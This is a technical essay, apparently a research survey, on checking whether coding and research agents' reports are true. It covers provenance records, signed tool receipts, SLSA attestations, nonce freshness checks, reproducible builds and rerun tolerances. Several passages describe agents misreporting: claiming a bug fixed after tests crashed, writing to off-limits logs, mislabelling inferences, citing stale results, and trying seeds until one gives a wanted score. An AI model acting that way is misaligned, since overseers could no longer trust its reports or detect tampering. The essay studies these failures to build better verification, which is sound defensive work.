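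Gao also separates a failed check from one that never reached the code in question, and counts the second as "unknown". In one attempt, the agent's edit broke a function the test program needed to start. Both sets of tests therefore crashed before testing anything, but the agent reported the bug as fixed. R2's crash is the same kind of result, because it doesn't show whether version B is more or less accurate than version A. A gate should treat an unknown result as missing evidence.

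### Measuring how traceable a report is

Checking single claims also makes it possible to score a whole report. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose four measures for research agents, which search the literature and write reports on what they find. They consider a report auditable only if checking it takes far less effort than producing it did. Two of the measures concern provenance:

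```
coverage  = claims with a complete path back to their sources / all claims

soundness = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations
```

To measure soundness, a program estimates from 0 to 1 how strongly the source implies the claim, and counts the citation as sound if the estimate is above a chosen threshold. The other two measures are the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses, and the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

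Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with an invented report on whether language models answer more accurately when they can look up documents. The report has three claims and four links between claims and sources. Only one claim has a complete path, so coverage is 0.33, and only one link holds up, so soundness is 0.25. An agent could raise coverage by attaching some source to every sentence, so the two measures should be used together. Rasheed and colleagues propose the measures but don't test them on real agents.

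Neither measure would reliably detect stale evidence. The proposed record includes a timestamp for each source, but none of the four formulas uses it. A report that quotes last month's price from a saved web page could score 1.0 for both coverage and soundness. The 0.874 claim has a complete path to results.json, and a program that checks only the file's contents would probably mark the claim as supported. A matching measure of freshness would be the share of traceable claims whose evidence comes from the version the claim describes, or from one whose differences don't affect the result. The gate already makes that comparison for each claim, so calculating the share would require no further checks.

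## Who writes the record, and how an old one can pass as new

A gate compares an agent's report with a record of its runs. If the agent can write to that record, it can make a false report pass, by mistake or on purpose. Transluce found some agents writing to logs that were off limits. Denying agents write access to the record prevents this, but a genuine record of R1 can still pass as evidence about version B.

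### Three possible writers

The agent can write the record itself, or the tool that it calls can do so, or a separate service that the agent can't alter. They leave different errors open:

| Writer | Honest mistakes that remain | Deliberate misreporting that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Naming the wrong run or version, or forgetting a run | Inventing, changing or deleting entries |
| The tool, such as a test runner | Missing an input, or hashing a file after an edit | Changing the tool or its log, if the agent has access to them |
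| A separate service | Missing an input, or hashing a file after an edit | Doing work that bypasses the service |

With any of them, the agent can also cite a genuine entry for the wrong run.

A record that the agent writes itself contains only what the agent believes, so it will match the agent's report when the gate compares them. A test runner does not depend on those beliefs, because it starts the run, receives the exit code and can hash the files itself. This is enough to prevent most honest mistakes, but not deliberate misreporting, because a coding agent can usually edit any script or log in its workspace. A separate service avoids this by running on another machine or under another user account.

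A separate service helps only if it gets the results from somewhere other than the agent. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol in which agents attach evidence to the claims they send each other. The protocol stores the evidence in a log that the agent can't write to, and each entry shows whether the agent reported the result or a trusted program ran the command and reported it. The receiving program marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. In Ghosh's tests, it marked as unproven all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own reports.

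The tool may also belong to another company. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that any online service an agent calls should sign a receipt for the call and publish it, encrypted, in a public log. This adds about 0.45 milliseconds of computing per call, and neither the agent nor the company running it can forge a receipt. But a service could sign false receipts to help the agent's operator, or sign two receipts for one event. Actions that don't involve a participating service leave no receipt, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero. R1 ran on the agent's own machine, so this method would not have recorded it.

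### What in-toto and SLSA record

Software developers already have standard formats for records kept by a separate writer. An attestation is a signed statement about how a process produced an artifact. The writer signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly those bytes.

The in-toto project defines the outer structure. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject (the artifacts it covers, with their hashes), a predicate type (the kind of statement) and a predicate (the details). SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines a predicate for provenance. A simplified statement for R1 could look like this:

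```
subject:
  results.json               sha256 c405
predicateType:               SLSA provenance v1
predicate:
  buildDefinition:
    buildType:               training run
    externalParameters:      command = "python train.py"
    resolvedDependencies:
      preprocess.py          sha256 3f9a
      train.py               sha256 55e1
      train.csv              sha256 91de
  runDetails:
    builder.id:              lab-runner
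    metadata:
      invocationId:          R1
      startedOn:             2026-12-01T10:00:00Z
      finishedOn:            2026-12-01T10:12:00Z
```

The output hash is in `subject`, and `builder.id` identifies the platform that ran the work and is responsible for the record. The inputs are split between `externalParameters`, which holds the values a user passed in, and `resolvedDependencies`, which holds the files or commits the run fetched. In SLSA's example, the user asks for the branch "main", and `resolvedDependencies` lists the commit that "main" pointed to at the time. A freshness check has to use the commit, because the branch name stays the same when the code changes.

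SLSA doesn't require all the information such a check needs. The run's ID and times are optional. The list of dependencies is only "best effort", even at the highest level, so a valid statement could leave out the shared lookup table that preprocess.py reads. In-toto matches artifacts by hash alone, so if two runs write identical files, the statements for both runs apply to either file.

A build tool usually can't fill in the whole statement. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* explains that Bazel records the work it planned and the results, but the identity of the builder and the source has to come from the continuous integration (CI) system, which builds and tests each change.

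The levels in SLSA's *Build* track indicate how far a reader can trust the statement:

| Level | What it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | The build platform generates provenance, which may be incomplete and unsigned | Helps to prevent mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Reveals tampering after the build; forging it takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
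| L3 | The platform also keeps runs from influencing each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Forging it takes an exploit beyond most adversaries |

L1 would already be useful for an agent that makes honest mistakes, because an automatic record of R1's inputs is enough to expose the error in the running example. The higher levels mainly protect against deliberate tampering. SLSA describes L0 as suitable for software that developers build and run on the same machine, "such as unit tests", and agents produce much of their evidence in the same way. A team would have to move a test run to a hosted platform to get a signed record of it.

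### A valid signature on an outdated result

Suppose R1 ran on an L3 platform, which signed the statement above. At 10:21 the agent saves version B of preprocess.py, and R2 then crashes. A program that checks R1's statement now finds:

```
signature matches lab-runner's public key            pass
lab-runner is a trusted builder                      pass
results.json on disk and in statement  c405 = c405   pass
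preprocess.py on disk and in statement b27c = 3f9a   FAIL
```

The signature is still valid, which proves that lab-runner made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. The statement is also still true, because R1 did use version A. But the signature is no evidence that the result applies to the current code. Only the last comparison tests that, and a program that just verifies signatures never makes it.

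Ghosh's benchmark contains 712 false messages based on real test runs, downloads, file edits and human approvals. PCM rejected 626 of them, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10, all of which cited stale evidence. Five of the 10 cited a passing test run, although the same tests had failed after a later code change. The other five cited a version of a file that a later one had replaced.

The rate is only 1.4% (10 of 712) because the benchmark contained few messages of this kind. PCM accepted every one of them, as did the two simpler baselines and Ghosh's models of six existing protocols, although some of these checked signatures carefully.

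Ghosh suggests that receivers refuse evidence that is too old or that predates the last change they know of. They should measure age by the oldest record in the evidence, because a sender can always add newer ones. For a file, the receiver can compare hashes directly. PCM's next version may also include every log entry since the cited run, which would reveal R2's crash in the running example. It may also record which version of the code each test ran on.

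A signature also doesn't help if the service hashed preprocess.py only after the edit, because it would be a valid signature on a false record. *CATP* (2026), which describes signed receipts for agents' permissions, avoids a similar error. Each receipt copies the policy's hash from the log entry made when the system decided, instead of recomputing it from the current policy file. *CATP* also notes that a receipt can't independently prove that the machine that wrote it was honest.

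### Signed receipts for tool calls

Several recent systems sign a receipt for every tool call an agent makes. They are good at exposing calls that never took place, but most were not designed to catch stale results.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs the agent signs each receipt with a key that the language model never sees. The receipt includes the tool's name, hashes of its input and output, the time, and the main facts from the output. A program then compares the agent's answer with the receipts. On 1,800 artificial examples in four languages, it detected 91% of the false answers and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct ones. It took about 12 milliseconds per answer.

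The six types of false answers included reporting a tool call that never happened and giving a wrong count, but none involved an outdated receipt. In the running example, the agent opens results.json after the crash, and the software signs a receipt showing that the file contains 0.874. The claim "accuracy is 0.874" matches that receipt, so the check would probably pass it.

Basu's receipts also rely partly on the model to label each claim as a direct observation or an inference. A model that deliberately mislabelled its inferences could get some of them past the check, but it couldn't produce a receipt for a call that never happened.

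*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing to a separate process between the agent and its tools. This process distinguishes calls that succeeded, calls that ran and failed, calls that the tool rejected before running them, and calls during which the tool crashed. Only a successful call can support a claim that something is done. If the tool returned R2's crash as an error, the agent could not use R2's receipt to show that the run had finished.

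A second program looks for claims about completed actions in the agent's reply and matches them with receipts. In a test with 60 live replies, it flagged 25 of the 26 unsupported replies but also 13 of the 34 supported ones.

Epistemic Guard accepts receipts from the current turn, meaning the agent's work since the user's last message, and can also set a maximum age. Neither limit depends on the version of the code. R1, the edit and R2 could easily happen in one turn, so R1's receipt would still count as current after the edit. The protection also depends on the agent having no other tools, such as direct command-line access, which most coding agents have.

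Hashing more of a tool call doesn't necessarily reveal that the code it runs has changed. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), each receipt includes hashes of the tool's arguments and response. But the command `python train.py` stays the same when the code it runs is edited, so the hash of the arguments does too. To detect the edit, the receipt must also include a hash of the code.

AI companies' own signatures serve a narrower purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines four vendors, cites Anthropic's signatures on Claude's reasoning as an example. They let Anthropic's systems confirm that Claude wrote the text, but they don't give outsiders a verifiable history of what happened.

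### Timestamps, nonces and epoch IDs

Remote attestation lets a device prove to another computer what software it is running. An old proof is of little use, because somebody may have changed the software since. *RFC 9334*, from the IETF, an internet standards body, therefore describes three ways for a verifier (the program that checks the evidence) to tell how recent a signed record is. A test runner and a gate can use the same methods.

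| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The signer includes the time, and the verifier rejects records above a certain age | Both need accurate clocks, and the signer's must be trustworthy |
| Nonce | The verifier sends an unpredictable value, and the signer includes it in the record | Takes an extra exchange of messages, and the verifier has to remember each nonce |
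| Epoch ID | A separate service regularly sends everyone a new value, and the signer includes the latest one | Someone who can delay these messages can make an old record look current |

A timestamp is reliable only if the signer is honest and has an accurate clock. Figuera points out that someone who steals a signing key can write any date into a receipt. The public log adds its own time when the receipt arrives, which the thief can't change, so Figuera uses that time to decide which receipts to reject after a theft.

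Epoch IDs suit a system with many runs, because the verifier doesn't need to send a value to each run. If the service issues a new ID every ten minutes, a record with the current ID is at most about ten minutes old. Because messages take time to arrive, verifiers often accept the previous ID too, which raises the limit to about twenty minutes.

*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) shows formally that evidence with a time limit can't be used after it expires, but it can be counted any number of times before then. An agent could submit a flaky test's one lucky pass five times before it expires, so the gate should count each run ID once.

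### A nonce exchange for a test run

Suppose the agent has fixed the crash and committed version B, and a gate has to check whether the tests pass. The runner is a separate service with its own signing key.

1. At 10:30 the gate generates a random nonce, for example 7d20, and sends it to the runner with the hash of version B's commit.
2. The runner copies that commit into an empty folder, checks its hash and runs the tests.
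3. The runner signs a record containing the nonce, the commit hash, the test command, the exit code and the number of tests that ran.
4. The gate checks the signature. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that no earlier record has used it, and that the commit is the one in the agent's claim.

The nonce proves that the runner signed the record after 10:30, because nobody could have predicted 7d20 before then. It doesn't prove which code the runner tested. The commit hash ties the record to version B but doesn't show when the tests ran.

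| Record | Nonce matches | Commit matches | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New run on version B | Yes | Yes | "The tests have just passed on version B" |
| Earlier run on version B | No | Yes | "The tests passed on version B" |
| New run on version A | Yes | No | "The tests have just passed on version A" |
| Earlier run on version A | No | No | "The tests passed on version A" |

Most reports need only the commit hash. The earlier run on version B is still fresh evidence if none of its other inputs has changed, and requiring a new nonce would force the agent to repeat it. A nonce is useful when the agent claims to have done a new run, or when the result depends on something no hash covers, such as a live web service.

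Even a matching nonce doesn't quite prove that the tests ran after 10:30. IETF warns that a signer may have produced the values long before it signed them. A runner could receive the nonce, find an old result for the same commit and sign that. To rule this out, the gate has to trust the runner to say how old the result was when it signed. It can then calculate an upper limit for the age:

```
age  ≤  (time of check − time nonce was sent)      on the gate's clock
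      + (time of signing − time of result)         on the runner's clock
```

For example, R1 produced its score at 10:11:58. If a runner signed that score at 10:30:28 and the gate checked it at 10:31, the upper limit on the score's age would be 1 minute plus 18.5 minutes, or 19.5 minutes. A gate that accepts scores up to five minutes old would reject it. The two clocks don't have to agree, because each subtraction uses only one of them.

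The check in step 4 is easy to leave out. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) examined an open-source verifier built on the IETF's design. For two of the five types of evidence it examined, the verifier never compared the nonce it had sent out for the session with the one in the signed record, so it accepted old records as current. It still repeated the session's nonce in the final result, which made it look as if it had checked freshness. After Sokolov added the comparison, the same record passed in its own session and failed in a new one. The project has since approved a change that makes the signed nonce available for comparison, though not the comparison itself. A team can check its own gate for this fault by submitting an outdated record from an earlier test and confirming that the gate rejects it.

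*Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) combines these checks for databases. Before new data goes live, a service signs a pass containing the destination, the hash of every file and a nonce. The database accepts the pass only for that destination and only once. The database must keep the list of used nonces permanently, because losing it in a restart would allow old passes to work again.

### Trust in shared caches

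When a build tool takes a result from a shared cache, the result is only as reliable as whoever stored it. The tool can hash the downloaded file to check that it arrived intact, but this doesn't show that the file came from the inputs in its key. If an edit during a run caused version A's score to be stored under version B's key, everyone who asks for version B's accuracy will receive 0.874, even though all the hashes match.

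The main defence is to limit who can write to the cache. Bazel's documentation suggests letting only the CI system write to it, while developers' machines just read from it. This also suits agents, since an agent's mistake then affects only its own workspace. By default, Nix instead accepts a package from a cache only if it is signed with a key the user trusts. The signature identifies who supplied the package, but an independent rebuild is a better test of whether the contents are right.

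SLSA L3 requires the platform to prevent runs from influencing each other, even within one project. But SLSA's provenance format doesn't directly record what a build took from a cache, so the reader has to trust the platform named in `builder.id`. A signed statement that a build finished today can therefore cover a file the platform made last week. If the agent claims that the tests have just run, the runner should turn off cached results and note this in the signed record.

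## What reproducible-build research teaches about rerunning work

A signed record shows who vouches for a result and which files they say it came from. To check the result itself, somebody has to redo the work and compare the outcomes. Software developers have studied this problem for more than a decade, because most people install ready-made programs and can't see whether they came from the published source code. One way to find out is to build the program again from that source and compare the two copies.

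### Reproducible, rebuildable and hermetic

According to the Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the specified artifacts. The software's developers decide which artifacts must be identical, usually leaving out logs, and which parts of the environment must match, such as library versions. Anyone can then test the claim by comparing hashes.

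A build may also succeed without producing the same bytes. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, call software rebuildable if it is still possible to create the artifact at all. Neither property is the same as being hermetic, which concerns only what a build can read:

| Case | Hermetic | Rebuildable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
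| A sandboxed script writes the current time into its output | Yes | Yes | No |
| A script reads a shared lookup table that nobody declared, and the table hasn't changed | No | Yes | Yes, until someone edits the table |
| A script downloads the newest version of a library each time | No | Yes | No, once the library changes |
| A sandboxed build needs a declared library that its website has deleted | Yes | No | No longer |

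An undeclared lookup table is the most misleading case for an agent. Two runs that read the same table can produce identical output, which suggests that the record lists everything that matters even though it omits the table.

### How much software builds identically

The largest study of old builds used Nixpkgs, the package collection of the Nix package manager. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt packages from 17 snapshots of the collection, spaced about four months apart from July 2017 to April 2023. They compared the output of these 709,816 builds, which took 14,296 hours, with what Nix's own servers had produced at the time.

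In every snapshot, more than 99.6% of the packages still built. The share with identical output rose from 69% in 2017 to 91% in 2023, apart from a sharp drop in June 2020. An update to pip, Python's package installer, caused the drop by changing how pip compiled Python files. Only 6% of Python packages came out identical in that snapshot, but 98% did by April 2023. If many of an agent's results suddenly stop matching, a shared tool is a good place to look first.

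Nix controls a build's inputs by running it in a sandbox, yet roughly 9% of packages still differed when rebuilt in 2023, so controlling the inputs doesn't guarantee identical output.

Debian has two test systems that measure reproducibility differently (Debian, 2026). The older one varies the build conditions to find anything that affects the output. For forky, the next version of Debian, Reproducible Builds reports that 95.4% of packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs are reproducible in these tests, 3.3% are not and 0.9% fail to build.

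The newer system tries to repeat the original build under the same conditions, using a file that Debian saved at the time, and compares the output with the package Debian distributes. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) reports that 97.2% of forky's packages for the same type of PC matched in May 2026. By then, Debian had started keeping most non-reproducible new packages out of its next version, along with packages that had stopped being reproducible. Developers can ask for exceptions.

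The same distinction applies to an agent's experiments. An agent can test whether its record of a run is accurate by repeating the run with the same seed, library versions and machine. To test whether the finding depends on one of these, it has to change that one and run the experiment again. An agent that gets 0.874 twice with the same seed has done only the first test.

Results are much worse when developers control the environment less carefully. Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, had previously confirmed as reproducible. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) used two automatic tools to rebuild 10,449 releases from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

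Two other studies looked at Docker, which packages a program with its libraries and settings in a container image, following instructions in a text file called a Dockerfile. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) built images from 2,000 GitHub projects twice in a row with the same tools. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) took 5,298 image builds that had succeeded in 2023 and repeated them less than two years later.

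| What the researchers rebuilt | Still built | Identical, among those compared |
|---|---|---|
| Nixpkgs packages, 2023 | Over 99% | About 91% |
| F-Droid app versions that were once reproducible | 83.7% | 94% |
| PyPI releases, with each of two tools | 68% and 57% | 15% and 19% |
| Docker images, twice in a row | 56% | 2.7% |
| Docker images, after almost two years | 72% | 4 of 1,116 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The F-Droid sample contains only apps that had already passed a test, for example, and the last row compares the files inside the images rather than the hash of each whole image. But the gap between Nixpkgs and Docker is too large to come only from such differences. Nix specifies the exact version of everything a build uses, while a Dockerfile often installs whatever version of a library is current.

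The hash of a Dockerfile is a poor record of the environment for a freshness check, because rebuilding from the same Dockerfile can install different package versions. In half of the images rebuilt after almost two years, at least 22.6% of the packages had a different version, and only 70 of 1,096 images had all the same versions. An agent that recorded the Dockerfile's hash would find a match and miss these changes, so it should record the hash of the finished image.

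### Why the output differs

Most causes are mundane, and many have a simple fix:

| Cause | Example | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The program contains the time of the build | Use a fixed time |
| File order | An archive lists files in whatever order the disk returned them | Sort them first |
| Paths | The output includes the name of the folder where the build ran | Always use the same folder, or remove the name |
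| Machine details | The output lists the number of processor cores | Leave them out |
| Randomness | The compiler adds a random build ID | Use a fixed seed, or compute the ID from the contents |
| Changing versions | The script installs the latest library | Name an exact version |
| Leftovers | The image contains installation logs and caches | Delete them before saving the image |

Dates are the best-known cause. The usual remedy is an environment variable called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which holds a time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Build tools that support it write this time into their output instead of the current time. A script can set it to the time of the latest commit:

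```
export SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=$(git log -1 --format=%ct)
```

Two builds of the same commit then contain the same date, whenever they take place.

Setting a fixed date is sometimes enough to make a build reproducible. In *AROMA+*, Keshani, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) tested 100 Java packages whose developers had not set the option for a fixed build time. Of the 61 that still built, eight differed from the published version almost entirely in details such as file dates, and another 26 differed only in small descriptive files that the build tool writes. For one package, they set the computer's clock to the original release time and got an identical file. They found the option in only 9,603 of about 480,000 projects.

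But many differences have causes other than dates. In the Nixpkgs study, 14.8% of the analysed packages with differences contained embedded dates. An automatic search for four common causes, including dates, explained the differences in fewer than one in five of the analysed packages. Solarin set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH and told Docker to rewrite the file dates. This made another 209 images identical, but 884 of the 1,123 that built still differed. Of the differing images Solarin examined, 43% had different system logs and 37% had different caches or databases.

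An agent's own scripts can easily cause the same problem. Suppose R1 had written this to results.json:

```
{"accuracy": 0.874, "finished": "2026-12-01T10:11:58Z", "host": "worker-7"}
```

A perfect repeat of R1 would produce a results.json with a different hash, because the file includes the time the run finished. The time and the machine's name belong in the record of the run, so that results.json contains only the result. This also allows early cutoff when a later step reads the file.

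### What agreement between rebuilders proves

If a build is reproducible, people who don't trust each other can each check it. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes the aim as letting several third parties reach a consensus on whether someone has compromised a build. An attacker who controls one build server can sign a false record, but can't make other people's computers produce the same altered program from clean source code. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the software security foundation OpenSSF, uses the term "verified reproducible build" for a result that somebody has independently confirmed.

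Several groups already run such checks. Levsen counts five or six independent rebuilding services for Debian and asks for more, so that users don't have to put all their trust in Levsen. For Nix, Malka and Engelen (2026) built Lila, which collects build reports from volunteers. When a build finishes on a volunteer's computer, Lila hashes the build instructions and the output, signs a statement linking them, and sends it to a server that compares it with other people's statements. Lila has collected more than 150,000 reports. The builds run on many computers, but users still depend on one server to collect and display the reports.

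Agreement between independent runners is stronger evidence than one party's record, but it shows only that the output matches the source. Levsen points out that insecure software is still insecure even if it builds reproducibly. Similarly, if version B accidentally trained on some of the test items, three independent runners could all get exactly the same high accuracy, and the claim that version B classifies new items this well would still be false.

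The rebuilders can also share a mistake. If they all download the same faulty library or read the same undeclared lookup table, they will agree on the wrong output. And if they all rerun version A, their agreement on 0.874 is no evidence about version B.

Even with a signed record, a tool can rebuild the wrong version. Dietrich and White describe this happening with release 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python package. One of their tools, macaron, took the commit from the package's attestation. That commit had started the release process, but a later one had changed the version number to 1.5.2. Macaron therefore built the earlier source, and the build succeeded but produced version 1.5.1. Anyone who checked only whether the rebuild succeeded would have credited the result to the wrong version. Macaron's developers have since fixed this.

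Most mismatches are harmless, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of tampering. Over 80% of the PyPI rebuilds did not match byte for byte. Dietrich and White built a comparison tool that ignores differences such as code formatting, comments and the version of a trusted build tool. Among rebuilds whose source code matched the published release, it accepted 60.2% of those from macaron and 78.9% of those from the other rebuild tool.

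The tool also records which rule removed each difference, so a person can check that the rule was reasonable. An agent comparing two result files should do the same. It could ignore the order of fields, for example, but it should decide what to ignore before it sees the differences.

### How close a rerun has to be

Comparing hashes is a good way to check a rerun of any step that should always give the same output, such as cleaning a dataset or converting a file. It doesn't suit a training run with random elements or a call to a hosted language model, because the results can differ even when both runs are reported honestly. The person checking those steps needs to know how large a difference to expect.

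Separating the two kinds of step makes it possible to check the arithmetic without repeating the training. If R1 saved its prediction for every test item, anyone can recompute the score from them and should get exactly the same number. The rest of this example assumes a test set of 2,000 items, so a score of 0.874 means that the classifier got 1,748 right.

The 2,000 items are only a sample of those the classifier might meet. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one random sample to another:

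```
standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )
               = √( 0.874 × 0.126 / 2000 )
               ≈ 0.0074
```

The 95% confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy on all items of this kind extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.859 to 0.889. This is the wrong range for deciding whether to accept a rerun, because reruns on new items vary more than it allows and most reruns on the same items vary less.

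**The same classifier on 2,000 new items.** Both scores now have a sampling error, so the expected difference is larger:

```
standard error of the difference = √( 0.0074² + 0.0074² ) ≈ 0.0105

0.874 ± 1.96 × 0.0105  =  0.853 to 0.895
```

A rerun score below about 0.853 or above about 0.895 would cast doubt on the report. A score of 0.857 would not, even though it lies outside the confidence interval.

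Rerunning the same classifier on the same items introduces no sampling error between the runs. If the program is deterministic, it should again get 1,748 items right, and even a result of 1,747 needs an explanation. The explanation may be harmless. For example, a different processor can round numbers slightly differently and change a prediction that was very close to the decision boundary.

**A hosted model on the same items.** Suppose a hosted language model classified the items instead, and its answers varied a little each time. The agent asks again, and 40 of the 2,000 answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the model is the same as before, the direction of each change is like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 27 to 13 happens only about 4% of the time, and it changes the number of correct answers by at least 14. With 40 changed answers, a rerun score at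 or below 0.867, or at or above 0.881, would suggest that something else had changed, such as the model.

**A new training run on the same items.** Here the formula for sampling error is of no help, because the difference comes from the random choices made during training. The agent has to measure it by training several times with different seeds. Suppose it fixes version B's crash and gets these five scores:

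```
0.855   0.856   0.858   0.860   0.861

mean = 0.858        standard deviation s ≈ 0.0025

expected range for one more run
  = mean ± 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5)
  ≈ 0.850 to 0.866
```

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The reported 0.874 is well outside the range, so it probably didn't come from an ordinary run of version B. Yet each of the five scores would have passed the test for a new sample, so using the wrong tolerance would have hidden the error.

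Even with the right tolerance, rerunning does not reliably detect stale evidence. If version B were one percentage point less accurate than version A, a rerun on 2,000 new items would fall outside the limits only about 16% of the time. If the two versions were equally accurate, no number of reruns would reveal that the agent had cited the wrong one. Comparing the hash of preprocess.py reveals the error immediately, though a rerun is still needed to measure version B's accuracy.

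These limits also reject about one correct report in 20. A gate that checks dozens of scores should use wider limits or repeat the run before rejecting a claim. Someone should set the limits and the number of runs in advance, and the agent should report every run. Otherwise the agent could keep trying seeds until one gave 0.874.

### Why old work stops running

None of these comparisons is possible if the work no longer runs. In scientific workflows, researchers call this problem workflow decay. *Provenance and data differencing for workflow reproducibility analysis* (2014) cites a study by Zhao and colleagues of about 100 workflows published between 2007 and 2012. More than 80% either failed to run or failed to produce the expected results.

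The usual reason is that something outside the workflow has changed or disappeared. *Reusability Challenges of Scientific Workflows* (2023) examined workflows for Galaxy, a platform for scientific data analysis. In 12.38% of them, at least one step used a tool that Galaxy had removed, and 39.09% needed updated tools before anyone could reuse them. Another 3.91% failed to load.

Updating the tools may get a workflow running, but the result is then evidence about the updated workflow. If an agent repairs a year-old experiment by installing newer libraries and gets 0.861 instead of the reported 0.874, it can't tell whether the original report was wrong or the new libraries changed the result.

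The F-Droid study found a similar pattern. Missing dependencies caused about 76% of the failed builds, and missing source code caused another 10%. Older versions failed more often. But 94% of the apps that built were identical, so the main difficulty was getting the build to run.

F-Droid also hadn't recorded which version of Debian it used to build each app, so Nanni and colleagues had to infer it from the publication date. When they chose the version by hand for 34 apps that had failed to build, 20 of them built successfully. A better record would have saved this work, but it wouldn't have helped with builds that needed a deleted library.

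The tools used to test a build can change too. In 2021, F-Droid apparently retested its whole collection on one day, and every app version from before 2018 failed, including some that had passed earlier. The researchers suspect that an update to the testing tools was part of the reason. So a failed rerun doesn't by itself show that the original result was wrong.

*Cloud Infrastructure Provenance Collection and Management to Reproduce Scientific Workflow Execution* (2018) points out that provenance records don't prevent decay, because they don't contain the data and services they describe.

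Among the 2023 Docker builds, 3,620 had logs that included both the address and the hash of the finished image. When the researchers looked for these images less than two years later, 2,079 were gone. The hash could still have confirmed that a copy was the right one, but the address no longer had one.

Nixpkgs did so well partly because Malka and colleagues took the source code and dependencies for their builds from Nix's public cache, which had never deleted old packages. They did not test how many packages would build from the original download sites. They also mention discussions about removing old files from the cache, which would make such a study harder to repeat.

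To keep R1 repeatable, the agent would have to save the scripts, train.csv, the lookup table and the container image, as well as their hashes. It is best to test the saved copies soon after the run, on another machine without network access. If something is missing, the rerun will probably fail while the original is still available to copy.

Losing train.csv wouldn't make R1's 0.874 stale for version A, but nobody could rerun the work to check it, or train version B on the same data for a fair comparison.

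## What the tracking costs

Saving R1's dataset and container image takes disk space, and tracing the files that R1 reads makes the run slower. An agent could avoid most of this by rerunning everything just before each report. Tracking is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than the reruns it prevents. It has five costs:

- Runs take longer while a tool records them.
- Records and saved files take up storage.
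- Each check has to hash files and look up earlier runs.
- False alarms cause unnecessary reruns.
- People have to declare inputs and maintain the tools.

A record also uses tokens whenever it enters a language model's context.

### Slower runs

A tool that logs file accesses does a little extra work each time a program opens a file. Programs that mostly calculate slow down only slightly, while programs that handle many small files can slow down enormously. Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors*, ran five tools on the same set of workloads. They repeated each combination three times on a single processor core and compared the elapsed time with that of an untraced run:

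| Extra time | fsatrace | CARE | strace | RR | ReproZip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching genetic sequences (BLAST) | 0% | 2% | 2% | 93% | 8% |
| Data science in Python | 5% | 85% | 84% | 150% | 346% |
| Compiling with gcc | 4% | 136% | 206% | 321% | 344% |
| Copying files | 37% | 641% | 380% | 232% | 5,791% |
| All workloads (geometric mean) | 0% | 45% | 66% | 146% | 193% |

An overhead of 100% means the run takes twice as long. The fastest tool, fsatrace, also records the least. It logs file operations but not which process started which. CARE and ReproZip copy the files a program reads so that somebody can repeat the run, and RR records enough to replay the program in a debugger. Grayson and colleagues consider fsatrace the only one of the five fast enough to leave on all the time. But their measurements are noisy. In one web test, programs appeared to run 23% faster with fsatrace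 than without it.

R1 took 12 minutes. At the slowdown rates for Python data science, fsatrace would add 36 seconds, strace about 10 minutes and ReproZip over 40 minutes. R1 would probably slow down less, because training is mostly calculation, while the Python workloads include importing libraries, which opens many files.

Rattle, which uses fsatrace, adds some work of its own. Spall and colleagues compared it with Make on a small C program. On Linux, Rattle took 7% longer (1.27 seconds instead of 1.19), mostly because of tracing. On Windows it took 46% longer, even with antivirus software turned off. *LaForge* reports a median overhead of 16.1% across 14 software packages, or 1.5 seconds per build. In later tests, after the tool became Riker, the median was 8.8%. For LLVM, the largest package, the tool added six minutes to a 25-minute build in the earlier tests and three minutes to a 77-minute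 build in the later ones.

CamFlow records activity across a whole Linux system from inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Its developers published their measurements in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017), and *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) gives later ones. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, tested it again and got much higher figures:

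| Source | Workload | Measure | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* | Building the Linux kernel | Elapsed time | 2% |
| *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* | Postmark, which imitates an email server | Elapsed time | 11% |
| *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* | The database operation that slowed down most | Requests per second | 22% |
| *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* | Postmark | Benchmark result | Up to 15% |
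| Houssel and colleagues | Postmark with different settings | Processor time | 45% |
| Houssel and colleagues | 50,000 web connections | Processor time | 55% |

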